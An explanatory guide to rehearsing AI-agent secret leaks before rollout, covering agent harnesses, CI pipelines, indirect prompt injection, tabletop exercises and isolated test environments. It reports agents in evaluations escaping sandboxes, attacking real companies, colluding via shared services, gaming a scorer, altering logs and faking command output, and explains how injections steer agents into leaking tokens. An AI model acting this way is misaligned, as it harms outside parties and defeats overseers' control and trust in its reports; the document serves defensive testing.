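# Testing AI agents for secret leaks before production, with tabletop exercises, planted credentials and controlled prompt injection

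## What is rehearsed before rollout, and why agents leak secrets

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or a code repository, over several steps. Companies use agents to review code, sort bug reports and answer support tickets, and much of that work puts the agent close to passwords, access tokens and keys. A company can rehearse a leak before it lets an agent near real secrets. Engineers run the agent in a non-production pipeline, which is a copy of the working system with no real users, data or credentials, and place fake secrets where the agent can reach them. They then give the agent harmless versions of the instructions an attacker might plant, and watch whether the fake secrets leak and by which route. Separately, the people who would handle a real leak talk through an imagined one.

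### Agents, harnesses and build pipelines

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or remember anything between calls. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) identifies the minimum additions as memory, which carries state across calls, and tools, which act on the environment. The software that supplies them is called the harness. In its simplest form, the harness runs a loop. It sends the model text, reads the reply, carries out any requested action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that the harness also chooses what the model sees, so a secret can enter the model's view even if the model never looked for it.

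Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter definition. A harness has a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters and leaves the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. For leaks the last part matters most. A network rule that stops the agent from reaching unknown websites is such a control, and a sentence in the prompt asking the model to keep secrets is not. (Software testers also use "harness" for a program that runs set tasks and grades the results afterwards. An agent harness acts while the work is going on.)

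A build pipeline, often called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), is the set of automated jobs that test, package and release software. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the usual tool is GitHub Actions. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it runs. An event, such as a member of the public opening an issue, starts a workflow made up of jobs. Each job runs a list of steps on a machine called a runner. Traditionally, those steps were fixed commands written by a maintainer. Now a step may start an agent, which reads the issue and decides what to do about it.

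Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 such workflows from 10,792 repositories. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent for this purpose, another 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. Some of those files may never run, but the practice is common.

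### Why the credentials lie within reach

A credential, such as a password, an access token or a cloud key, proves to a computer system that its holder may do something. Build jobs hold many credentials because a job that publishes software has to log in somewhere. GitHub automatically creates a new access token at the start of each workflow job, which works only for the job's repository and expires when the job ends. Maintainers add other credentials by hand. They give a secret to a step by passing it as an input or as an environment variable, a named value that programs on the machine can look up.

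GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that by default everything in a job shares a single trust domain, and that tokens sit in environment variables and configuration files open to every process on the machine. This shared access made automation fast and easy to combine, and it did little harm while every step was a fixed script. An agent with a shell has the same access. If an attacker's text misleads the agent, it can read configuration files, login keys and workflow logs, and then post what it finds in a public comment.

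Agent makers arrived at the same arrangement for similar reasons. Anthropic first built its hosted agents with the harness, the session log and the workspace in one container, a walled-off compartment on a server. This made file edits simple and meant the engineers didn't have to design boundaries between services. But model-generated code ran beside the credentials, so an injection only had to get the model to read its own environment, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains. Anthropic has since moved the credentials out of that code's reach. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the shared container as a common choice.

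Keeping secrets away from an agent takes work. GitHub wanted its own workflow agents to have no access to secrets, so it put the agent in a separate container behind a firewall, with a proxy that holds the key for the model provider. Coding agents also need compilers, scripts and the state of the repository, so GitHub could not just run them in a bare environment. A team that adds an agent to an existing job gets none of this protection unless somebody builds it or adopts a product that includes it.

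An agent this close to secrets can leak them without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review and instead collected variables from the whole computer, leaking live passwords.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Attackers can cause such leaks deliberately through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a ticket or a web page. The agent may obey them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has put invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve it, which requires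 no access to the recruiter's software.

The trick works because a model receives all its input as one long text. Before each call, the harness joins the company's instructions, the user's request, the CV and the results of earlier tool calls. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes them as "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes, and the model predicts each next token from everything before it. Nothing in that calculation reliably separates a command from material to work on. Developers can label the untrusted part, and this helps, but the labels are more tokens in the same sequence. If the model outputs a request to run a command, the harness may well run it.

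Prompt injection resembles an older attack on databases, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers fixed that problem with parameterised queries, which set in advance which part is the command, so the database never interprets the rest as one. David C argues that such a boundary can't be built into a language model, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that a stranger can trick it into using its privileges. On this view, injection may never be fully preventable, and designers should limit what a misled model can do.

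An experiment in *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) supports this account of the mechanism. Rahman and Kim gave models a fake token and a rule to protect it, then asked for a summary of a web page that contained an instruction to send the token elsewhere. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, leaked nothing in 200 trials with openly worded instructions. When the instructions presented the leak as a routine part of the task, two of the wordings succeeded in every trial. Rahman and Kim then deleted the rule to test whether it had been holding the model back. Leaks should have risen sharply if it had, but the rate for the reworded attacks went from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference within the variation between identical runs. The model seems to have taken the instruction as part of its task.

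The rates are a poor guide to how any other agent will behave. The token never leaked in 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, and Rahman and Kim could not determine why. Isbarov and colleagues observe that leading models increasingly resist instructions in the text of an issue or a proposed code change. The outcome depends on the model, the wording and the software around the model, so a company can learn how its own combination behaves only by testing it.

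### Three conditions for a leak

An attacker can steal a secret through an agent only when the agent has access to the secret, takes in text that an outsider can influence, and has some way to send data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can send data to an outsider through ordinary actions such as posting a comment, fetching a web address, loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

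The theft fails if any one condition is missing. An agent that holds no secrets may still obey a stranger and fill a repository with junk, but it cannot leak a key. An accidental leak, such as the one Udinmwen reports, requires only a secret and a way to send it out, so keeping strangers' text away from an agent does not prevent every leak.

Agents in public repositories are usually exposed to untrusted text from the start, since anyone can open an issue. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 reusable components they had gathered as candidates for AI-assisted pipeline steps and found that 21 had an explicit setting for who may start them.

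Some security engineers turn the three conditions into a design rule. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written by McKerchar for the security company Sophos, cites the "Agents Rule of Two". It allows an agent at most two of the following: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems, and changing anything outside itself. The rule is somewhat broader than Willison's version, since deleting a customer's record counts as a change even if no data gets out. McKerchar accepts that some valuable agents can follow the rule, but argues that the ones companies really want need all three, and reports pilot projects that failed because their agents could do too little. If that is right, many companies will knowingly run agents that could leak, and they need to find out how. McKerchar called the threat "mostly theory", meaning that the best-known cases were demonstrations. However, Wang and colleagues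 cite one chain of attacks, Clinejection, that began with an issue and made it possible to publish a software package without authorisation.

When the three conditions are met, a leak is possible. To prevent it, engineers need to know the leakage path, which is the full route a secret takes from where it is stored, through the agent or harness, to a place where an outsider could read it. Every leak needs an exit, the channel through which the data leaves, and an attack also needs an entry point, where untrusted text reaches the agent. Two agents may hold the same key and read the same reports, yet one leaks the key through a public comment and the other through a log that nobody realised was public, so blocking public comments would stop only the first leak.

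### The bug-report agent

A hypothetical software company keeps its code in a public repository and accepts bug reports from anyone with an account. Each new report starts a job in the build pipeline that runs an agent. The agent reads the report, searches the repository for the relevant code, chooses labels such as "crash" or "duplicate", and posts a comment asking for any missing details. Nobody checks the comment before it appears. The job also holds a cloud key as an environment variable, because an older version of the job copied crash files to the company's cloud storage and the engineers who added the agent never removed the key. The agent therefore runs in a job that holds a secret, reads text written by strangers, and can post publicly. This set-up is ordinary. Wang and colleagues adapt their main example from the repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a workflow gives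 an agent the title and text of each new issue and applies the labels it picks.

### People at a table, secrets in a pipeline

Before rollout, this company needs to find out what its agent would do with a hostile bug report and what its staff would do if the cloud key turned up in a public comment. These questions call for different kinds of rehearsal. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a tabletop exercise as a discussion. A facilitator presents an emergency and asks questions, and the participants talk through their roles and decisions without touching any equipment. A test measures whether a system works, in conditions as close to normal operation as possible. The guide was written mainly with backup and recovery in mind, so planting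 hostile text for an agent stretches its definition of a test, but the company can still use a test for its agent and a tabletop exercise for its staff.

*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) is a tabletop scenario from Synergetic Solutions, a consultancy that sells such exercises. In it, an invented booking company's agent for answering support tickets starts changing the records of customers not mentioned in the ticket. The cause might be a fault in the agent, a stolen key or something a customer typed, and the chief executive, the support lead and the engineers have to act before they know which. The exercise can show whether they would switch the agent off in time and who has the authority to do so, which measuring the agent would not reveal.

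A technical test leaves those people out. Rahman and Kim's laboratory is a small example, with a fake secret and imitation tools that only record what the model tried to send. They ran each test twice, once with a clean page and once with a poisoned one, and counted an attack as successful only when the model kept the secret in the clean run and leaked it in the poisoned run. A company can go further by running a copy of its actual harness and jobs with planted secrets (fake credentials or unique strings with no legitimate use), provided the copy cannot touch real systems.

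Testing in a live environment can reveal leaks that a simulator misses. In the pipelines that Isbarov and colleagues studied, a routine step that downloads the repository also writes the job's access token to a settings file. A simulated shell has no such file, so an agent that obeys an instruction to read it gets nothing back, and the simulator records a failed attack. On a live runner, the same command returned the token. Of 14 attack routes that worked in live runs, the best of three simulators identified four and the other two identified none, though the simulators weren't designed to model build pipelines.

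Each rehearsal supplies material for the other. Someone at the bug-report company's tabletop exercise will probably say that the agent cannot see the cloud key, and a test with a planted key can settle whether that is true. The discussion also identifies which secrets would do the most damage if they leaked, so testers can start by planting fakes where those secrets are stored. In turn, a leakage path found in a test makes a better scenario than an invented one, because nobody can dismiss it as impossible. The facilitator can hand out the test logs as evidence. If the logs do not show which file the agent read, participants have to decide what to revoke without that information.

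## How a tabletop exercise for an agent leak works

Most companies with a security team already have a plan for ransomware or a stolen password, and a tabletop exercise can show whether it would also work for a leak through an agent. Few have updated the plan for AI, according to *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026). Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to add an AI procedure to their existing plan rather than write a separate one, which would cause confusion. The same leaders can then rely on habits they already know.

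### Why an agent leak strains an ordinary plan

An ordinary response plan usually starts from a trace of intrusion, such as a malicious program or a login from an unexpected country. A leak through an agent may leave no such trace. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Playbook Breaks* that a prompt injection need not involve malware, a stolen login or a break-in to the network. The agent uses its own valid access to do something it is allowed to do, such as posting a comment, and the monitoring tools record another successful request. The bug-report company might notice nothing wrong until somebody used the cloud key, perhaps weeks after it leaked.

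The agent's behaviour also varies between runs, so the same hostile text can mislead it in one session and fail in the next. This makes a leak harder to reproduce than an ordinary fault. If an engineer feeds the suspect bug report to the agent again and nothing happens, the agent may still have leaked the key the first time. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore want investigators to work mainly from records of the original session, which requires those records to have been kept.

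Brennen (2026) of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that finding the cause of an incident can take weeks. The guidebook recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, stating what to do with the system while nobody understands the fault. Without one, staff may overreact. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) describes the risk that a team that cannot tell how far an incident reaches will suspend far more than necessary.

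*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes two categories of incident for the US standards institute NIST: attacks on AI systems, and harm from their misuse or malfunction. A prompt injection falls under the first, and an agent that leaks a password by accident falls under the second. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, makes a similar distinction. If an attacker induced an action through an injection, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a "control incident". The distinction is useful for reporting, but a team that has just received an alert won't know which category applies, so its first actions should be the same in either case.

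### Who sits at the table and who may decide

*Cloud-native tabletop exercises*, from the security company Wiz, recommends a mix of decision-makers, responders, observers and a facilitator. For an agent leak, the responders include a security lead and the agent's owner, who is the engineer responsible for what the agent does and can access. A platform engineer, who runs the build pipeline, can say whether a proposed step is technically possible. A lawyer works out whom the company must notify, and someone from communications knows how long a customer message takes to prepare. The person who would lead the real response should not be the facilitator, because they need the practice. Another person writes down the decisions.

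Senior managers can make people less candid. An engineer is less likely to admit that nobody has changed a key for two years when the boss is leading the discussion. Wiz suggests that the head of security can take part at a small company if the facilitator sets no-blame rules, but may do better to observe at a large one.

Meghnagi and colleagues list at least four natural owners of an AI incident: the security operations team, the AI platform team, the application owner, and the privacy or legal office. If they have not agreed beforehand on who does what, each may wait for the others to act. For every serious action, the company needs to name someone with the authority to order it and someone with the technical access to carry it out. These are often different people. For example, a security lead may have the authority to revoke a key but no login to the cloud account. Each role also needs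 a deputy.

Who approves an action should depend on how much disruption it would cause and whether anyone can undo it. An on-call engineer can safely pause the bug-report agent, since the worst result is a backlog of unsorted reports. Revoking a key that several systems share may halt a software release, so the security lead should make that decision. Nobody can take back a message to customers, so the chief executive will probably want to approve it.

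### From the starting event to the follow-up tasks

The organiser first chooses what to learn from the exercise. SANS, a security training company, has a useful list of nine readiness questions drawn from a July 2026 incident that began with agents escaping a test. The victim's detection tools raised alerts, but at the wrong severity and over a weekend, so nobody on call heard about them. Most of the questions can be answered with a time or a fact. One is whether anyone would get a call within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Others are how long the company would take to replace every credential, what a randomly chosen service account can reach, and whether the limits on an agent's privileges actually constrain it. SANS calls the list a self-check and uses it to recommend its own courses, but the questions are useful without them. Two or three are enough for one session.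 SANS also asks whether the team has rehearsed two severe incidents in the same week, but that exercise is better left until the team has managed a single incident.

A few days before the session, the facilitator sends everyone a short description of the agent and the pipeline, so that nobody has to spend the start of the session working out what the agent does. The session opens with ground rules, and those of Synergetic Solutions are a good model. Nobody receives a grade. Some reports in the story will turn out to be wrong, as in real incidents, but the narrator never misleads the players. Participants must answer with the people, tools and plans they have today, so they can't say "we would check the logs" if the company doesn't keep them.

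The facilitator then announces the starting event, the first sign of trouble, and follows it with scenario updates, each giving new information that requires a decision. Wiz advises writing updates on which two reasonable people could decide differently, and regards their disagreement as often the real finding. For example, forty-five minutes into Synergetic Solutions' script for the booking company, an engineer learns that the model supplier has just released a new version and blames it for the agent's strange edits, and a colleague starts drafting a note to tell customers so. Fifteen minutes later, another log shows that an outsider used the agent's credential almost ninety minutes before the suspicious ticket existed, so a team that sent the note now has to retract it.

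The note-taker keeps a decision log throughout the exercise. Each entry records the time, the decision, who made it, what they knew and what they wanted to know but couldn't find out. The last item is the most useful later because every missing fact points to a log, contact or permission the company lacks.

The participants hold a short debrief before they leave, while they still remember what surprised them. The organiser writes the full report afterwards from the notes. In Wiz's experience, exercises most often fail at this point, when everyone agrees the session was useful but nothing changes. Wiz recommends giving each finding an owner, a due date and a status, and reviewing the list after 30 or 60 days.

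### Two hours with the bug-report agent

Suppose the bug-report agent has been running for a month. The company has planted a key in the agent's job, next to the real cloud key, and any attempt to use the planted key triggers an alert. The exercise runs from 10:00 to 12:00, and the facilitator spends the first ten minutes on the rules and the setting.

At 10:10 the facilitator starts the scenario by announcing that someone at an unknown internet address tried to log in to the cloud service with the planted key at 02:10 on Saturday. The alert went to a shared mailbox, and the facilitator asks who reads it on weekend nights. The team must decide whether this is an incident and who leads the response. Whoever is on call should be able to declare an incident alone, and the security lead then takes over. The team needs the alert and a list of every place where the company put the key. If the company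 put it only in the agent's job, the leak came from the job or from someone who can read its settings.

The second update comes at 10:25. The agent's owner has opened the summaries that the agent writes after each run, and they look normal. According to them, the agent read a report, chose a label and asked for a version number. Should the owner stop the agent anyway? The summaries are weak evidence, because an attacker may have misled the model that wrote them. The team would learn more from the harness's record of tool calls, the job's network connections and the comments themselves, including deleted ones. Collecting these takes time, and stopping the agent causes little disruption, so the owner should be able to stop it without asking anyone. Some participants may prefer to let it run and watch for the attacker. Brennen says a response policy should cover this choice between surveillance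 and interdiction. When customers depend on an agent, a partial measure may be better, and Meghnagi and colleagues recommend practising how to cut off a single connected tool within minutes. Here the owner could remove the agent's permission to comment and let it keep labelling reports.

At 10:45 the platform engineer points out that the real cloud key was stored beside the planted one, so the company should assume the attacker has both. The facilitator adds that the release job uses the same real key, and a release is due at noon. The security lead must either revoke the key now, which breaks the release, or leave it active while the platform engineer issues a replacement. To choose well, the lead needs a list of every job that uses the key and the cloud service's log of recent use. The engineer says the log will take a while, and an attacker may be using the key in the meantime, which is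 a strong argument for revoking it without waiting. The planted key can stay in place, since it opens nothing and may raise further alerts.

At 11:00 the team learns that the harness deletes full prompts after seven days and that the earliest suspect run was six days ago, so someone has to copy the records before they disappear. The security lead can order this and the platform engineer can do it, but prompts may contain personal data, so the lawyer should decide who may read the copies and how long the company keeps them. Meghnagi and colleagues list, as a minimum, the prompts, the model's outputs, the tool calls, any searches of stored documents, and the identity of the user or system behind each request. Hengesbaugh adds the session context and the agent's memory. The copies should also record the model version and the harness settings, or nobody will be able to tell what produced the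 behaviour. Ideally the team would have saved all this before it stopped or revoked anything, and failure to do so counts as a finding.

At 11:15, the company asks its model supplier which model version answered the suspect requests and what records it holds, and gets an automatic reply promising an answer within two working days. Then someone discovers that the unknown address belongs to a cloud service on which the supplier runs its own tests. One of the SANS questions is whether the plan states whom to call, what to request and what you owe customers if a vendor's internal test breaches your systems. The lawyer needs the contract at hand, and whoever manages the account needs an emergency number. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, has a section on dividing responsibilities between providers and consumers, and Hengesbaugh wants companies to start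 writing incident terms into their vendor agreements. The team cannot wait until Tuesday for the supplier's answer, because the key has leaked even if the intruder turns out to be a supplier's test.

A second supplier problem can arise here if an analyst pastes the suspect bug report into a commercial model and its safety filters block analysis of hostile text. SANS and Meghnagi et al. both recommend arranging access to an alternative model before an incident.

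The cloud log arrives at 11:30. It shows that four minutes after the first alert, the same address used the real key to list the names of stored crash files. Nobody knows whether the intruder downloaded any, because the company never turned on logging for downloads. The team has to decide what to tell customers. The lawyer establishes whether a law or a contract requires notice and how quickly, the communications lead drafts the message, and the chief executive approves it. They need to know what crash files contain and whose data is in them. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest asking what the attacker could have reached as well as what the attacker did, which matters here because the log doesn't show whether any files were downloaded. The first message can separate what the company knows from what it suspects, and it should not blame the supplier.

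The facilitator stops the story at 11:45 without revealing who used the key. In the last fifteen minutes, the note-taker reads out every question nobody could answer, and the participants choose an owner for each.

### What real exercises have produced

In June 2024, the US government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, more than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. The agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry, led the session. Participants worked through an attack involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information across their organisations. Clayton Romans of the Collaborative told CyberScoop that the companies new to this work needed a common vocabulary with the older partners, and building one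 was part of the aim.

Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* describes the day of the exercise from one participant's perspective. OpenAI, Amazon, Nvidia, Palantir and the FBI took part. The account's lessons are general: government and industry should collaborate, share information early and watch the AI supply chain. It omits which step went wrong, how long anything took and where the participants disagreed.

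A second exercise, described in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025, and Raunak and Cihon adopted its definition of an AI incident in May 2026 as their working definition of an attack on AI. The playbook covers cooperation between organisations, so it is little help to a company that does not know which of its engineers may revoke a key. For the supplier part of a scenario, a company can adapt a ready-made package on vendor compromise from CISA (2024), which leaves blanks for the organisation's name and the date.

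More recent material does involve agents, but most of it is scripts. Another example besides the booking company is Synergetic Solutions' *The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026), in which a small web agency finds that outside AI agents have altered its clients' sites through an account nobody remembers approving. In-Q-Tel's 60-minute role-play, which Brennen describes, is about a biased detector of fake videos rather than an agent. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA recommended drills and simulations for control incidents among a set of voluntary practices.

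There is little evidence that such exercises improve a company's response to an agent leak. Wiz and Synergetic Solutions both sell exercises, but neither gives results from teams before and after one. Companies have little reason to publish their own weaknesses, so the lack of published findings does not mean that the exercises fail. The reasons to run them are the sort of gap they expose and the little time they take, which is a few hours for several people.

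### From discussion to a list of tests

A tabletop exercise cannot show whether the agent would leak secrets, and even experienced engineers can guess wrong. A company that treated a good discussion as proof that its agent was safe would be worse off than one that had never held the exercise.

A technical test has limits too. It can show that the planted key reached a public comment, but not that nobody owns the agent at weekends, that prompts are deleted after seven days, or that only one engineer knows which jobs share the real key. Those gaps make any leak more damaging, including an accidental one, so they are worth fixing even if the agent never fails a test.

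Some findings from a tabletop exercise are only estimates. An engineer who says they can revoke a key in ten minutes may never have done it, and SANS asks when the company last replaced its credentials "for real rather than on paper". The team can check the estimate by timing the revocation of fake credentials in the non-production pipeline.

The discussion also produces guesses about how a secret could get out. After the exercise, the organiser goes through the decision log and marks every statement about what the agent can read or where its output goes. Each becomes a suspected leakage path that an engineer can test. The bug-report exercise might yield these:

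| Statement at the table | Suspected leakage path | Test with a planted key |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent can't see the cloud key." | Environment variable, agent's shell, public comment | Put the planted key in the variable and search the agent's comments for it |
| "We would delete a bad comment at once." | Public comment, notification email to everyone following the report | Delete a comment containing the key and check the emails already sent |
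| "Nobody outside reads the build logs." | Environment variable, command output, job log | Print the key in a test job and open the log from an outside account |
| "The job only talks to our own servers." | Environment variable, agent's shell, web request | Try to send the key from the job to an outside server that the testers control |
| "The supplier only sees bug reports." | Environment variable, tool result, model call | Record the text sent to the model and search it for the key |

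A confident "no" is as worth testing as an "I'm not sure", because otherwise nobody is likely to check it. Every row needs an owner and a due date, and stays open until someone has run the test.

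## Building a test pipeline that cannot harm real systems

To test the suspected leakage paths, engineers have to give the agent hostile text and let it act. If the text misleads the bug-report agent into posting a key, the harness really posts it. *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*, Amazon Web Services' advice to customers, starts from this problem. An agent that obeys an injection will send the email or overwrite the memory that the injection names, even in a test. The test copy of the system therefore has to resemble production closely enough for the findings to hold there, but have no route to anything real.

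The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guidance is for organisations that measure how well a model can attack or defend computer systems, sometimes with the model's safeguards reduced, and it does not cover production. Testing a bug-report agent is less risky, since the agent keeps its usual safeguards and its job is to sort reports. But much of the advice on containment still applies, because the agent can run code and use credentials on a network, which are the conditions that concern ASD.

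### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can break into software. The agents worked in containers without a direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. All the agents used this same service, which had flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI had assumed that this setup isolated the agents from each other and from the outside world.

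For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They reported that roughly 1,200 agents found one another through the package service, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to trick the automatic scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

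OpenAI had warnings before the new escape. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service, so it took the service offline and made some repairs. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the escape began the next day. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

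Anthropic's four incidents involved a simpler mistake. The prompts told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. All four happened in exercises where Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden string. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the first three to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, and reports that neither company knew about the open connection until a review in July. Anthropic found the fourth in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

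In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

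The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access to see what they could do under permissive conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agents took sustained actions against real people and organisations without the testers' approval. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs.

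These were all cyber-capability tests, in which the testers had asked the models to attack something and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. A bug-report agent is far less likely to try to escape its test environment. But Anthropic's mistake could do harm even if the model wasn't ingenious. People believed a connection was closed and didn't check it, and a small company can make the same mistake when it copies a workflow file.

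### What the pipeline needs

The work starts with a written scope. Without one, the people who build the environment and the people who run the agent can each assume that the other group has closed a connection. AWS asks testers to list, before each assessment, which agents, tools and data stores they may touch and which they may not. For the bug-report agent, the scope might include a copy of the repository, one runner and the agent's tools for searching, labelling and commenting, and exclude the public repository, the company's cloud account and the real crash files. ASD also recommends threat modelling, in which the team works out how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.

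In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to state the scope in every prompt, phrased as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment. In a leak test, however, an extra line about where the agent may send data could prevent the leak that the testers are looking for. The bug-report company would therefore do better to keep the production prompt and enforce the scope outside the model. ASD also cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards.

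The test also needs its own instance of the agent, with separate memory and tool endpoints, which are the addresses where the harness sends tool calls. If engineers copy the workflow and forget to change one address, the test agent may comment on a real customer's report. If the test and production agents share memory, hostile text from a test can stay there and later influence how the agent treats real users. Engineers should also keep test runs separate from each other. If one run saves a planted key in a shared build cache and the next run finds it there, engineers will trace the leak to the wrong place. Where several agents work together, AWS advises testing the links between them before testing the whole chain.

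Engineers can replace outside services with mocks, which accept the same requests and return plausible replies. AWS recommends mock or sandboxed versions wherever the test doesn't depend on the full production connection. Without them, a tricked agent could email customers or start a software release. The model is usually an exception, since a company that rents one has to call the supplier. By default, Anthropic allows its evaluation partners only that one outside connection and wants its key kept outside the environment. A proxy like GitHub's can hold the key. Whatever the agent reads during the test still goes to the supplier, which is another reason to keep real data out of the copy.

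Some test credentials have to work, such as the token the agent uses to post comments in the test repository. In controls added to its security manual, ASD (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that are not shared between applications or between development, testing and production. If the test token also works in production, a successful injection leaks a real credential. Even when the agent behaves well, test credentials can end up in logs and testers' reports, so AWS advises replacing them after each assessment. Sharing a credential can also let agents communicate with each other. At OpenAI, many workloads used the same credential for the package service, and in May agents left messages for each other there without exploiting any flaw.

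The network should refuse every connection except those to a short list of named destinations. Such a rule would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but agents can still get out through a permitted service, as OpenAI's did. Engineers therefore need to find out what each permitted destination can itself reach. OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access. The bug-report company could download the packages it needs before each run and then remove the package service from the list.

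Someone then has to test the rule. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis*, the security engineer Phil Venables argues that a broken control looks the same as a working one until something tests it. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. A company can do much of this with a short script on the runner that tries to contact an outside server the company controls. The newsletter also describes Agent Egress Bench, a set of 197 test cases for the filters between an agent and the network. Anthropic also asks partners to have the model itself look for a way out, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. That seems excessive for an agent that labels bug reports, but sensible for one with broad control over a company's servers.

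If the test network blocks outside connections, an agent's attempt to send a planted key to an outside server fails, and the engineers see at most a refused request. They can then mistake a blocked leak for a run in which the agent never tried. The failed connection may also change what the agent does next, since it might give up or look for another way out. Engineers can avoid both problems with a collector, a server inside the test network that answers in place of outside addresses, stores whatever arrives and forwards nothing. It shows them what the agent sent and where it meant to send it.

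The logs must be stored where the agent cannot change or delete them. ASD (2026) recommended comprehensive logging, among other measures, on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents in that incident altered some action logs, but that the investigators did not see them change the source of the transcripts. The agents also found a way to appear to run one command while running another, and more than 7% of the transcripts in the sample contained false output from small trials of this trick. Storing the log safely is therefore not enough if the agent can influence what goes into it. Engineers can compare the harness's record with those of the collector and the firewall, which come from different machines. An ordinary agent has no reason to forge logs,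 but a clean-up command in a build script might delete one by accident, and a run with missing evidence could then count as a pass.

Finally, the team needs a way to stop the test, and ASD wants operators to have tried it. Cancelling a job may leave a process running or a token active. In a drill, engineers can start a harmless run, stop it, revoke its token and cut off its network, then check that the agent can no longer act. An opinion piece in TechRadar recommends documenting how long each step should take and holding such drills before giving the model sensitive data. The agent should also have a way to end its own run, given what the early version of Opus 4.6 did when it could not.

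A shutdown switch is little use if staff hesitate to use it, as OpenAI's did in June. OpenAI now expects people who receive a severe alert to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An automatic stop can help when nobody is watching, but it should not depend on the model's own explanation. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors failed to flag the Mythos 5 attack because they treated as true the model's claim that nothing it touched was real. A stop triggered by unexpected network traffic does not rely on such claims.

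### What a safe copy can hide

Most of these precautions make the copy less like production, and some of the differences can hide a leak. In the simulators that Isbarov and colleagues tested, one attack failed only because a file was missing. A missing file can also trigger a leak, as a missing configuration file did in the case Udinmwen describes. A careless copy with files missing might therefore leak where production would not, while a very tidy copy might never trigger this kind of leak.

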